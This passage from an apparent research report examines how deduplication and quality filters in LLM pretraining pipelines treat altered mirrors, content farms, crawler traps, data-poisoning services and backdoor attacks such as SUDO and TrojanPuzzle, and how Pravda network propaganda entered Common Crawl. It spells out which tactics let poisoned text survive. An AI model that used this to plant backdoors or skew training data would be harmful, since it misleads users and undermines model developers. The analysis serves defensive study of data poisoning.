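The method is therefore good at matching copies with small alterations that a reader might overlook, such as Ruwiki's replacement of a region's name. It also works against content farms that fill in templates. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that MinHash finds placeholder search-engine text repeated across many websites, and licences that differ only in their names.

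MinHash is common in large models' pipelines. *LSHBloom* lists GPT-3, Gopher and Llama 3 among the models whose developers used it, but the settings vary. Dolma 3's pipeline uses 26 bands of 11 numbers and sequences of five tokens instead of five words. In all but the largest groups, it then calculates the actual similarity of the documents to remove false matches. Reflection's pipeline usually compares candidate pairs by counting the token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other.

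### Which copy survives

Once the software has found matching documents, it groups them and keeps one from each group. In FineWeb, two documents can belong to the same group without matching each other if a chain of matches connects them. A heavily altered copy may therefore join its original's group because a third copy matches both.

Penedo and colleagues let chance decide which member of a group stays. If a group has *k* altered copies and *m* faithful ones, counting the original, an altered copy survives with probability

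$$P(\text{altered copy survives}) = \frac{k}{k+m}$$

Deduplication removes most of the advantage of running many mirrors. Nine altered mirrors of one original would otherwise add nine altered documents to the corpus, but after deduplication they add at most one. But deduplication sometimes deletes the only correct version. If it keeps one of the ten copies at random, it will keep an altered one nine times out of ten.

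Widely copied texts are safer than obscure ones. If a group of duplicates contains 99 faithful copies of a news story and one altered copy, the altered copy survives 1 percent of the time. If a preprint has only one faithful copy, a single altered copy survives half the time.

Running exact deduplication before MinHash changes these odds. If the nine mirrors carry identical text, it reduces them to one document, and the original then has an even chance of being kept. The formula with *k* = 9 applies only if the mirrors differ slightly from one another.

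Some pipelines keep the newest copy. The Dolma 3 pipeline keeps the copy with the latest crawl date in each group of duplicates, and *WanJuan-CC* (2024), a paper on an English web corpus, describes prioritizing newer snapshots. A copier can put a false publication date on a page but cannot change the date on which a crawler fetched it, which protects an old original if the crawler still visits it regularly. If the original has gone offline, these pipelines will instead keep a mirror that the crawler found later.

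Reflection's pipeline ranks the copies by source and quality, then removes the lower-ranked one. An altered copy in the original's style should score about the same on quality, so that score does little to identify the original. The source ranking could favour originals if the developers put trusted publishers first. For identical code files, the pipeline keeps the copy from the project with more stars and forks. Buying stars cannot bring in malicious code at that step, because the files are identical.

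Volume can also regain its value after deduplication. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb's methods to many languages, describes recording the size of each group and using it to decide how often to repeat the surviving document. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a corpus of European Portuguese pages, describes optional weights that grow in proportion to group size, with a cap for very large groups that are probably spam or standard text. If the surviving document appears *c* times for every member of its group, the expected number of altered documents below the cap is

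$$\frac{k}{k+m} \times c(k+m) = ck$$

The number of faithful copies cancels out, so on average the owner of the mirrors regains the full advantage of publishing many copies, although the result in any one group is all or nothing. The developers have a good reason for the weights, because people tend to copy useful pages. *Olmo 3* also treats the number of copies as a weak sign of quality, but Dolma 3's developers discarded that information and repeated pages according to their quality scores instead.

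### Within each snapshot or across all of them

The pipeline can remove an altered copy only if it compares the copy with another version. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all 96 of FineWeb's snapshots together, starting with the newest. This removed up to 90 percent of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. To their surprise, a model trained on the remaining data did little better than one trained without deduplication.

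FineWeb examined a snapshot from 2013, where deduplication had kept about 31 billion tokens and removed about 460 billion. Deduplicating the removed pages among themselves left 171 billion tokens. A model trained on these performed better than one trained on the pages that had been kept, which contained more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted text. Good pages had been removed because newer snapshots contained them too, while much of the junk stayed because it was unique. New text written for a content farm also passes through deduplication because it is unique.

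Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing copies from groups of hundreds of thousands, and that removing them from groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) followed their example and deduplicated each of its 101 snapshots separately.

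Deduplicating each snapshot separately gives every version of a page more chances. Suppose ten snapshots each contain nine altered mirrors and one original, and the pipeline picks a survivor at random each time. The corpus ends up with ten documents, of which nine on average are altered. The chance that the original survives at least once is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

compared with 0.1 if the pipeline chooses only once. With the numbers reversed, a single altered copy among nine faithful ones has the same 65 percent chance of getting in somewhere. Global deduplication would make both outcomes less likely, and whether a model learns more from the near-copies that remain is a separate question.

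Dolma 3 falls between the two approaches. Its pipeline removes exact copies across all 104 snapshots, but it looks for near-copies only within each of 32 shards, slices of roughly equal size that are processed independently. If the developers assigned pages to shards at random, an altered copy has a 1 in 32 chance of being in the same shard as its original. Otherwise both stay, unless one of them is grouped with a third version. Ten near-copies of a page would leave about nine documents on average, while 10,000 would leave no more than 32. This method therefore removes a much larger share of spam that fills thousands of pages than of a handful of mirrors.

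Li and colleagues divided DCLM-Baseline's data into 100 shards, and the corpus still contains many near-copies. They calculated that a global MinHash search would remove 85 percent of its 3.2 billion documents. The same search would remove nothing from RefinedWeb, whose developers had already used MinHash. Li and colleagues saw no sign that the remaining duplicates made their models worse, so they had little reason to remove more for the sake of performance.

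| Corpus | Where the pipeline looks for near-copies | Copy that stays |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Within each snapshot | A random one |
| DCLM-Baseline | Within each of 100 shards | Probably the first one read |
| Dolma 3, web pages | Within each of 32 shards | The most recently crawled |
| Beam | Within and across sources | The highest-ranked by source and quality |

Many corpora also combine web pages with other sources, and developers often deduplicate each source separately to save effort. *SlimPajama-DC* warns that this leaves any overlap between the sources in place. Dolma 3's developers deduplicated its web pages and academic PDFs separately, so an altered web copy of a paper can stay in the corpus alongside the PDF, though the model then at least trains on the correct version too. K2-V2's developers instead deduplicated all their data together, including 99 Common Crawl snapshots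 and their curated sources.

### When the original blocks crawlers

All these choices assume that the crawler has collected the original. If the publisher blocks crawlers and every available mirror is altered, then *m* is 0 and the formula gives

$$\frac{k}{k+0} = 1$$

Deduplication can then only choose between altered versions. A single mirror is enough, because it has no competitor.

Publishers increasingly block crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the tools people use against AI companies, cites a finding that over 28 percent of the most actively maintained and important sources in C4 became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. It also cites a figure from Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up: more than a million of its customers had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025.

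These figures make it plausible that mirrors sometimes replace their originals, but they do not measure how often. A blocked site may have no mirrors, or only faithful ones. A rule against AI crawlers may also not cover Common Crawl's crawler, which serves other users as well.

Many originals are still in snapshots taken before their publishers blocked the crawler. A pipeline that deduplicates each snapshot separately can keep those older captures. A pipeline that prefers the newest copy to keep its corpus up to date will discard them whenever it matches them with a mirror crawled after the block. The mirror's version then replaces the publisher's own text.

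### Comments and crawler traps

Researchers have not yet measured what happens to altered mirrors of known originals in a full pipeline. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of planted text.

Graf and colleagues tested a document-level deduplication filter in their 2026 study of comments planted on other people's websites, which used an estimation method they call HalfLife. The filter did not affect how many of the planted comments survived. The language and quality filters removed many of them, and only 5.5 percent of the pages that still contained a comment after text extraction passed every step.

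This result is better evidence about short additions to unrelated pages than about mirrors. Graf and colleagues replaced comments on many different pages with planted text that averaged 37.5 words. Even if two pages had the same comment, the articles above it would differ, so a filter that compares whole documents would be unlikely to match them. A mirror, by contrast, shares nearly all of its text with another page.

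Crawler traps resemble mirrors more closely because some of them reuse whole pages. A trap, also called a tarpit, is software that leads unwanted crawlers through an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's snapshots from January to June 2026 for the output of two traps and of Poison Fountain, a service that generates faulty text and code to spoil training data.

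| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| A blogger's home-made trap | 179 | 55 |
| Nepenthes, a published trap | 511 | 495 |
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |

The home-made trap served a small set of pages under many addresses, and one page appeared under 13 of them. Removing identical texts would eliminate 69 percent of its captures. When Zhang and colleagues ran the archived pages through copies of three public text pipelines, only near-duplicate removal and DCLM-Baseline's quality classifier rejected any pages from this trap.

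Nepenthes generates different text for each address and would lose only 3 percent of its captures to deduplication. Poison Fountain writes a new response to every request and would lose none of its 14 captures, although that is too few for a reliable rate. Similarly, operators of farms and mirrors can reuse text for almost nothing, but this exposes it to deduplication. Generating new text avoids the problem and, with a language model, is now cheap as well. New text is also harder to trace. Zhang and colleagues could not identify Poison Fountain's output by comparing it with known samples, so they used the crawl records to establish its source.

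## Do quality filters keep altered copies and content farms out?

Content farm pages and altered copies that get past deduplication still have to pass the quality filters, which are rules or trained classifiers that keep or drop a document based on its form or style. Developers tune these filters to produce better models, and almost none of the filters use any information about whether a page is true.

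### What the filters measure

Many pipelines filter first by web address. FineWeb's checks each address against a blocklist of adult sites, according to Penedo and colleagues. A blocklist contains only sites that somebody has already found, so it misses new farms and mirrors. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, observes that blocklists are nearly the only information about a site that production pipelines use. The exception is corpora that start from links people shared on social media. Otherwise, the filters use only the text of the page.

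The next filters apply rules about form, which most pipelines borrow from two older corpora. The Gopher rules, named after a DeepMind model, count words, symbols and repeated passages, and check that a page contains enough common English words. C4's rules remove cookie notices, placeholder text and lines that do not end like sentences. When Penedo and colleagues tried C4's rules on FineWeb, the sentence-ending rule removed about 30 percent of the tokens, and all the others together removed about 7 percent. They kept every rule except the sentence-ending one.

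They then looked for new rules by comparing the better and worse versions of the 2013 snapshot. They calculated more than 50 statistics for each version, picked out those that differed most, and tested 16 possible rules by training small models. The three that helped most concern sentence endings, repeated lines and very short lines. Together they removed about 22 percent of the tokens and raised the models' average test score by about 1 percent. The rules were chosen because they improved scores, which did not require knowing whether the removed pages were accurate.

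Trained classifiers score each document instead of checking it against fixed limits. For DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues trained one on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, from a collection of instructions with answers and from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The other half were random web pages. The pipeline keeps the 10 percent of documents with the highest scores. When Wikipedia articles replaced the good examples, the language model trained on the filtered data scored 35.7 on a set of 22 tests, down from 41.0. Because the classifier scores pages by how closely they resemble helpful explanations, a wrong explanation can score as high as a right one.

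FineWeb-Edu is a smaller corpus selected from FineWeb by a classifier. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, trained a classifier that uses much less compute to predict those ratings, and kept pages with a score of at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. They told Llama to judge pages by their value to primary and middle school pupils, so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. Research papers may therefore score poorly whether they are copies or originals.

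### Why a copy scores like its original

DCLM's classifier runs on fastText, a program that represents each word and each pair of neighbouring words as a list of numbers. It averages the lists for the whole document and calculates the score from the average:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(\mathbf{w} \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_i\right)$$

In this formula, *x* is the list for one word or pair, *n* is the number of words and pairs, *w* holds the weights that the program learned from its examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If a mirror site adds a 60-word paragraph to a 3,000-word paper, the new paragraph supplies about 2 percent of the average. If it swaps a single name, it changes one word and two pairs out of roughly 6,000. Neither change would normally move the score much, so the copy usually gets the same result from the filter as the original.

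The comment study by Graf and colleagues gives some support for this. Pages with planted comments survived filtering 5.5 percent of the time, compared with 7.2 percent for pages with their natural comments, and the difference was not significant. Having GPT-4.1 revise the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on what the filters had done, did not significantly raise survival. Whether a page survived apparently depended on the rest of its content. However, the comments were short, and a long insertion in a short page would affect survival more.

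*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes another pipeline for English pages and acknowledges that the software does not verify facts and may retain misinformation.

A few filters do judge pieces smaller than a document. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label individual lines from a sample of FineWeb, then trained a classifier on those labels to remove poor lines from a larger part of the corpus. Models trained on the cleaned text did better on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, with up to 25 percent less data. A filter like this might catch the sentence in the bicycle guide that recommends a brand of chain, if it sounds like an advertisement, but a sentence that gives the wrong tyre pressure in the guide's own style would be much harder to catch.

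### Wrong text and code in public pipelines

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether filters respond to errors. In August 2026 they collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, the service that generates faulty text and code. They excluded 29 that were mixed or unreadable and sorted the rest into 968 texts and 1,003 pieces of code.

Three members of the team then checked 322 of the responses by hand for programming functions that do not exist, misuse of real ones, false statements and broken logic. They found at least one of these defects in 66.5 percent of the code and 69.6 percent of the text. Broken logic was the most common defect in text, at 62.7 percent, while 41.8 percent of the texts stated an invented fact. Six language models given the same instructions were poor substitutes for the human checkers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement,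 the best model scored 0.57 against the human labels, and the humans scored 0.92 with one another.

Zhang and colleagues reproduced the public text pipelines of FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-Baseline and the public code pipeline of StarCoder2, a family of open programming models, then ran the responses through them. For comparison, they used 1,904 unfiltered responses from six 2026 Common Crawl snapshots, 2,000 unfiltered files from 104 GitHub projects, and 2,000 documents from each of two finished corpora, FineWeb for text and The Stack for code.

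The code pipeline hardly distinguished Poison Fountain's output from ordinary code. It passed 93.6 percent of the poisoned code, 95.0 percent of the raw GitHub files and 95.3 percent of the files from The Stack. Among the hand-checked code that passed, 65.2 percent was defective, almost the same share as before filtering. StarCoder2's rules remove near-copies, automatically generated files, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits. Poison Fountain's code has none of these problems, and 99.7 percent of it is grammatically valid. Checking whether the code refers to real libraries would not have helped either, because unresolved references were more common in The Stack (10.0 percent) than in the poisoned code (3.0 percent).

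StarCoder2's developers collected files from software repositories, while Poison Fountain serves its code from web pages. The 93.6 percent figure therefore applies to code that someone has uploaded to a public project, as attackers do when they clone GitHub projects.

The results for text depend heavily on the pipeline. The table also includes 2,000 genuine technical documents from seven open-source projects and output from the crawler traps Nepenthes and Iocaine.

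| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Nepenthes, imitating books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

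FineWeb's pipeline removed a much larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of ordinary English text, and C4's removed about the same share of each. Among the unfiltered pages that passed the language check, 33.2 percent survived FineWeb's pipeline and 46.8 percent survived C4's. Comparing against all the unfiltered pages makes poisoned text seem more likely than real pages to survive both pipelines, because only 28.1 percent of those pages were in English and all three pipelines discard other languages.

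FineWeb's pipeline removed Poison Fountain's text mostly because of its numbers and symbols, not its errors. A single Gopher rule, which requires most of the words on a page to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2 percent of the removals. Most of the text is written as technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols. Genuine documentation failed the same rule even more often, and only 0.3 percent of it survived. C4's pipeline, which does not use the Gopher rules, kept about half of the Poison Fountain text and half of the genuine documentation. Zhang and colleagues checked 27 of the Poison Fountain texts that survived FineWeb's pipeline by hand and found 23 defective. That is a higher share than before filtering, but 27 texts are too few to show that filtering raised it.

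DCLM-Baseline's pipeline removed almost everything, including 98.8 percent of the pages that had already passed FineWeb's filters. The fact that it kept only 0.1 percent of Poison Fountain is therefore weak evidence that it detected the poisoning. When Zhang and colleagues applied its classifier alone, 42.6 percent of Poison Fountain's text scored high enough to be kept, compared with 11.2 percent of real English pages from the crawl. The steps before the classifier must have removed most of the poisoned text.

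Poison Fountain's text also scored better on other measures of quality. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave it an average of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for FineWeb's pages, though both are far below the 3 that a page needs for FineWeb-Edu. Some pipelines discard text with high perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The median perplexity was 31 for Poison Fountain and 42 for FineWeb, so such a filter would rank the faulty text above the real pages.

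### Crawler traps and page format

Filters do better against text that makes no sense. Nepenthes generates text with a Markov chain, which chooses each word based on the few before it, so the phrases look normal but the page as a whole is gibberish. This text passes almost all of the Gopher rules because its word statistics come from real prose. All three pipelines still removed it, each at a different later step. Iocaine's pages have titles and links but no article, so FineWeb's extraction software found no main text in 1,999 of 2,000 pages.

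Pages from the blogger's home-made trap survived filtering much more often, although their text is also Markov gibberish. Of those that Common Crawl had archived, 69.1 percent survived FineWeb's pipeline and 63.6 percent survived C4's. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the trap's page format, filled it with other generated text, and varied the format one feature at a time. These changes alone made the survival rate in FineWeb's pipeline range from zero to more than 90 percent, and each pipeline was sensitive to different features.

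This result matters more for farms and mirrors than the average rates for the traps do. Most trap operators have no reason to make their pages look like articles, but a mirror has the format of a real article because it copied one.

### Published attacks and their clean counterparts

Filters may miss mistakes but still catch the kinds of text that researchers have shown to change a model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three published attacks, pairing each poisoned document with its clean version. They used 445 film reviews containing a trigger word, 180 pieces of code from an attack on programming assistants called TrojanPuzzle, and 2,000 examples from SUDO, an attack that makes a chatbot answer harmful requests when a trigger is present.

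| Attack | Difference after individual filters in sequence | Difference across whole pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −3.4 points | 0.0 |
| TrojanPuzzle | 0.0 | −3.3 to 0.0 |
| SUDO | +4.6 | −5.9 to +6.4 |

A negative number means that the poisoned version survived less often than the clean one. No difference was larger than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned version survived more often. SUDO replaces short refusals with fluent answers, which are more likely to pass the Gopher rules. Only a perplexity filter detected the trigger in the film reviews, and none of the three text pipelines uses one.

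These attacks target later training or separate classifiers, so their documents are not typical web pages. A difference of zero could also mean either that the pipeline accepted both versions equally often or that it rejected nearly all of both, which is plausible for text as short as a sentence from a film review. The test shows that these filters do not single out poisoned text, but it is poor evidence about how much of it would get into a corpus.

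### What survives when a model rewrites the corpus

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. No other common step could change a poisoned passage while keeping the page around it. Graf and colleagues tested rewriting on pages that had passed all of Dolma 3's quality filters. They planted four kinds of poison, split the pages into paragraphs of at most 225 words, and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

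| Planted text | What had to survive | Pages | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | The trigger and the garbled text | 257 | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | The exact repetition | 310 | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 300 | 6.7% |
| Claims that one company or product is better than its rival | The claim | 300 | 65.3% |

Rewriting almost eliminated the poison that depended on unusual strings of characters. In the third case, the harmful answers remained on 70.0 percent of the pages, but usually without the trigger, so a model could no longer learn to associate the trigger with the answers. The comparative claims survived far more often because they were ordinary sentences, and a faithful paraphrase preserves their meaning.

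Rewriting is therefore a much better defence against backdoors than against belief manipulation. The changes in altered copies, such as a renamed region or a different recommendation, are mostly of the kind that survives rewriting. A paraphrase may even make an altered copy harder to trace, because it removes the wording that an investigator could match with the original. The experiment used one model and one prompt, which asked only for a paraphrase. A prompt that also asked the model to correct or remove doubtful claims might do better, though the six models that checked Poison Fountain's output performed poorly.

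### A content farm inside a finished corpus

The best evidence on content farms comes from FineWeb2, a corpus that its developers had already filtered and released. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) examined its Slovak part, which contains 26.5 million documents. They gave a language model tools for searching and counting, let it read up to 300 documents, and asked it to find systematic faults without telling it what faults to expect. It found the same machine-generated content farm in all three runs.

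The farm had 1,408,437 documents, or 5.32 percent of the corpus. Because its pages were longer than average, it supplied 12.3 percent of the words. It was spread over 2,851 subdomains of two domains, firebaseapp.com and web.app, where anyone can host a site for free. It was nearly absent before 2022, made up 38.7 percent of the Slovak pages in one 2023 snapshot, and was still present in the latest snapshot. A native speaker who did not know the pages' sources judged 14 of 19 farm pages to be junk or not proper Slovak, compared with 2 of 25 random pages from the corpus.

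FineWeb2's pipeline had applied a language check, rules in the style of Gopher and FineWeb, and MinHash deduplication across the whole language. The language software classified the farm's pages as Slovak with an average confidence of 0.98, and virtually none of them had a near-copy. Šuppa and colleagues then tried stricter limits on language confidence and duplication, and required three other language detectors to classify a page as Slovak. The stricter limits were met by 86.6 percent of the farm's pages and 52.0 percent of the other documents, so tightening these filters would have increased the farm's share of the corpus.

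A simple rule about the web address finds every page counted as part of the farm, and a computer can apply it to the whole corpus in under a second. The difficulty was knowing which addresses to look for. Each run of the language model cost less than three dollars. A random sample of 300 documents was also enough to reveal the farm, because about 16 of them would belong to it, but a farm that made up 0.01 percent of a corpus would probably not appear in such a sample.

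Slovak has about five million speakers, so a single content farm can make up a much larger share of the Slovak web than of the English web. Graf and colleagues expect attackers to saturate smaller languages more easily for the same reason. The pipeline also had no trained quality classifier, and nobody has reported how many of the farm's pages such a classifier would have removed.

### Judging the site instead of the page

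The Slovak farm was easy to identify by its address and hard to identify by its text. This suggests that filters could use more information about sites. Ostendorff measured how much pages from the same site have in common by applying ten classifiers to 3.01 million documents from 532,628 sites. The measure was the share of the variation in scores that lies between sites:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

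Differences between sites accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in pages' quality scores, and differences between pages within a site accounted for the rest. A sample of three pages from a site predicted the quality of its other pages moderately well, with a correlation of 0.53.

A developer could therefore sample a few pages from each site and drop the lowest-scoring sites entirely. This would remove farms whose pages score badly, but not the Slovak farm if a classifier scored its text highly. It could also help a mirror, since a site full of copied research papers would score very well.

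Filters could judge pages by their links instead, because a farm's owner has less control over links than over text. But the usual link-based measures are poor guides to useful training text. When Li and colleagues kept only the 20 percent of pages with the highest PageRank, the resulting model scored 26.1, compared with 27.5 without that filter and 30.2 with the fastText classifier. Ostendorff simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the available pages. Choosing sites by harmonic centrality, the measure Common Crawl favours, collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as choosing at random. Choosing with perfect knowledge of each site's quality would have collected 4 to 8 times as many as choosing at random.

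*Hubs or Fringes* (2026) reports that models trained on data chosen by both links and text quality scored 1.5 percent higher than models trained on data chosen by quality alone. In the same experiments, pages from the edges of the web improved models' factual and common-sense knowledge more than pages from its centre did. This is a reason not to discard poorly connected sites, even though new farms and mirrors are likely to be among them.

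All these experiments measured whether links help to train better models, but links may be more useful for exposing farms. Ostendorff cites research from 2007 in which patterns of links identified web spam better than content alone. *CrediBench* (2025) comes closer to the problem of farms and mirrors, with a dataset for testing how well a site's text and links predict ratings of its credibility. None of the pipelines described here uses such a credibility score.

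### Stricter filters, looser filters and private ones

The strongest point in the filters' favour is that they discard most of the text they process. DCLM-Baseline's classifier keeps a tenth of the documents that reach it, and FineWeb-Edu contains less than 9 percent of FineWeb's tokens. A farm whose pages are no better than average would lose most of them, and would have to publish roughly ten times as many to get the same number into the corpus. The extra pages cost little if a language model writes them.

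Machine-written text may also score better than average. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a classifier trained on 200,000 examples of good text, of which 190,000 were textbooks, blog posts and how-to articles generated by a language model. A how-to farm that uses a similar model would produce text very close to those examples. *It's All Training* (2026) reports average FineWeb-Edu scores for samples of 100 English documents from each of several corpora. An entirely machine-written corpus scored 2.23, ahead of Wikipedia at 1.64 and FineWeb at 1.21. Its developers designed that corpus to be educational, so an ordinary farm would presumably score lower, but the classifier does not penalise text for being machine-written.

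Strict quality filters are least effective against mirrors of good pages. If the original scores in the top tenth for quality, so does a lightly altered copy, and a pipeline such as Dolma 3's may then repeat that copy several times in the training data.

Some developers are loosening the rules about form. *Beam Model Technical Report* estimates that the standard rules would remove 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in web pages about science, mathematics and code, about 1.8 trillion tokens in all, so Reflection separates these pages at the start and filters them differently. Similarly, the *CuraWeb* (2026) pipeline relaxes or drops several Gopher rules and sends mathematical, scientific and programming pages straight to trained classifiers.

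The developers have good reason to skip the old rules for technical pages, since those rules removed nearly all the genuine documentation in the test by Zhang and colleagues. But a Gopher rule also stopped most of Poison Fountain's text, by accident. Without such rules, filtering these pages depends on the classifiers, and DCLM-Baseline's classifier scored Poison Fountain's text higher than ordinary English pages. Nobody has yet tested the newer classifiers on text of this kind.

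The leading laboratories' own filters are also untested. Zhang and colleagues reproduced four public pipelines, and Graf and colleagues used one. A company with more money could have a strong model read every page that reaches the final mix, or keep its own list of trusted sites. Either method could remove farms that the public pipelines keep. The company could also rely on classifiers much like the public ones.

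## Has the Pravda network's copied news reached training data?

Several research groups believe that the operators of the Pravda network, which republishes pro-Russian news in many languages, want language models to learn from its articles. Common Crawl has archived about 40,000 of the network's English pages, so developers who build corpora from that archive may well have included some. Nobody has yet shown that a model learned anything from these pages.

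### What the network publishes

According to *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, later worked with the Finnish company CheckFirst to link the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea.

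The sites produce no news of their own. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* reports that they had published more than 3.7 million articles by April 2025. The articles cited the Russian news agency TASS 136,000 times, the agency RIA Novosti 99,000 times and the state broadcaster RT 54,000 times. One French-language channel on the messaging service Telegram was the source for another 53,600. New articles appear around the clock, which suggests that software does most of the copying and translating.

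The first country sites appeared in the summer of 2023 and targeted Poland, Germany and France. Many more followed before the European Parliament elections of June 2024. By April 2025 the sites for France had the most articles, 394,400, and the main English site had 257,800.

Estimates of the network's output differ. PULSE-Z cites a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue that found about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, or 2.2 million that year, and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025. NewsGuard put the 2024 total at 3.6 million, almost as many as DFRLab counted from 2023 to April 2025. DFRLab's figure is probably the most reliable, because CheckFirst collected the articles from the sites' data feeds.

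Translated copies can survive deduplication because MinHash can't match a German translation with its Russian source. A multilingual pipeline could therefore keep the same story once in every language. English copies on the network's American and British sites could still match each other if their wording is the same.

### Are language models the intended readers?

The claim that the operators are targeting language models is an inference from the sites' size and design. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, made this argument in February 2025 and called the tactic LLM (large language model) grooming. *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* (Xanni, 2025) quotes the main passage of the group's report, which describes a huge, fast-growing network of sites with so many faults that people would struggle to use them. The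 group concluded that the most likely audience was automated, including search eng crawlers as well as programs that collect training text. According to Resilience Media, the report gave LLM grooming as one of three possible motives.

Bad design is weak evidence of this motive, because many content farms that exist only to attract search traffic are also unpleasant to read. The operators also have a reason unrelated to AI for copying Russian news. The European Union has blocked RT and other state outlets since 2022, and DFRLab points out that republishing their articles at new addresses gets around such restrictions.

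The statements of intent to influence AI come from people other than the Pravda network's operators. In NewsGuard's report on the network, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) quote John Mark Dougan, whom they describe as an American fugitive turned propagandist. Dougan told Russian officials at a conference in Moscow that by promoting Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". They do not show that Dougan runs the network.

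The clearest written plans come from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) is a Bloomberg News article based on 73 leaked files. A January 2026 plan for Germany reported that 200,000 web pages had already been created and set a target of using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms a month. The plan did not define "train", and the agency may have meant chatbots that search the web.

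The agency also proposed a clone of Wikipedia aimed at Armenia, with Russia-friendly claims inserted into the most popular pages. Baker and Bengani found three sites that fit the description. One had a copy of Russian Wikipedia's article on the Armenian diaspora without its references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union. An altered mirror like this could poison a corpus, and the proposal is evidence of a motive, although the link between the agency and the three sites is circumstantial. The sites' web host suspended them in June 2026, about five months after they were registered.

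DFRLab now considers it almost certain that the Pravda network's operators want to influence language models. That may be right, but the evidence is still the network's behaviour and the plans and statements of people not known to run it.

### How many pages did Common Crawl collect?

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit published in April 2026, found that Common Crawl had 37 of the network's English articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The sites are easy to crawl because their robots.txt files allow crawlers and their sitemaps list the pages where the articles can be found. Ordinary news sites do the same so that search engines can index them.

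DFRLab thinks the crawler began to collect more pages because it had started to rank the domain more highly. Links from other sites may have raised its rank. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found hundreds of web pages that cite the network, including pages from The Washington Post, George Mason University and NewsGuard. Harmonic centrality counts a link from a critic the same as a link from a supporter, so articles that warned about the network could have made its pages more likely to enter the archive.

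A change of domain may explain some of the growth. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) reports that the operators began moving their sites to a single domain, news-pravda.com, in autumn 2024. The audit tracked that domain, so the figure of 37 may leave out English pages that the crawler collected at older addresses.

The 40,000 pages are no more than 16 percent of the site's output, since it already had 257,800 articles seven months earlier. They are also a tiny part of Common Crawl's billions of pages. DFRLab still predicts that they will almost certainly skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It did not test how many of the pages would survive a curation pipeline. In the experiment it cites, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model, which is different from changing the model's answers about a subject.

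The filtering tests by Zhang and colleagues allow a rough guess. If Pravda's pages passed the filters at the same rate as the ordinary English pages in those tests, about 13,000 of the 40,000 would survive FineWeb's pipeline and at most a few hundred would survive DCLM-Baseline's. Machine-translated articles might pass less often, and a developer who blocked the domain would exclude all of the pages.

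A claim could also reach a corpus through a more trusted site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia's contributors had repeatedly cited the network's pages. If an editor adds a false claim to an article and cites Pravda for it, blocking Pravda's domain does not remove the claim from Wikipedia's text.

### What a large open model could recite

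DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, to find out whether its training data included propaganda from the archive. The researchers entered the opening of a known article and checked whether the model produced the rest. A close match over a substantial passage is good evidence that the article was in the training data.

Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The researchers therefore could not run a meaningful test on Pravda and used three older propaganda sources instead.

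| Source | What Common Crawl had | What Llama produced |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article from January 2023 on supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures from 2023 | Almost the whole text |
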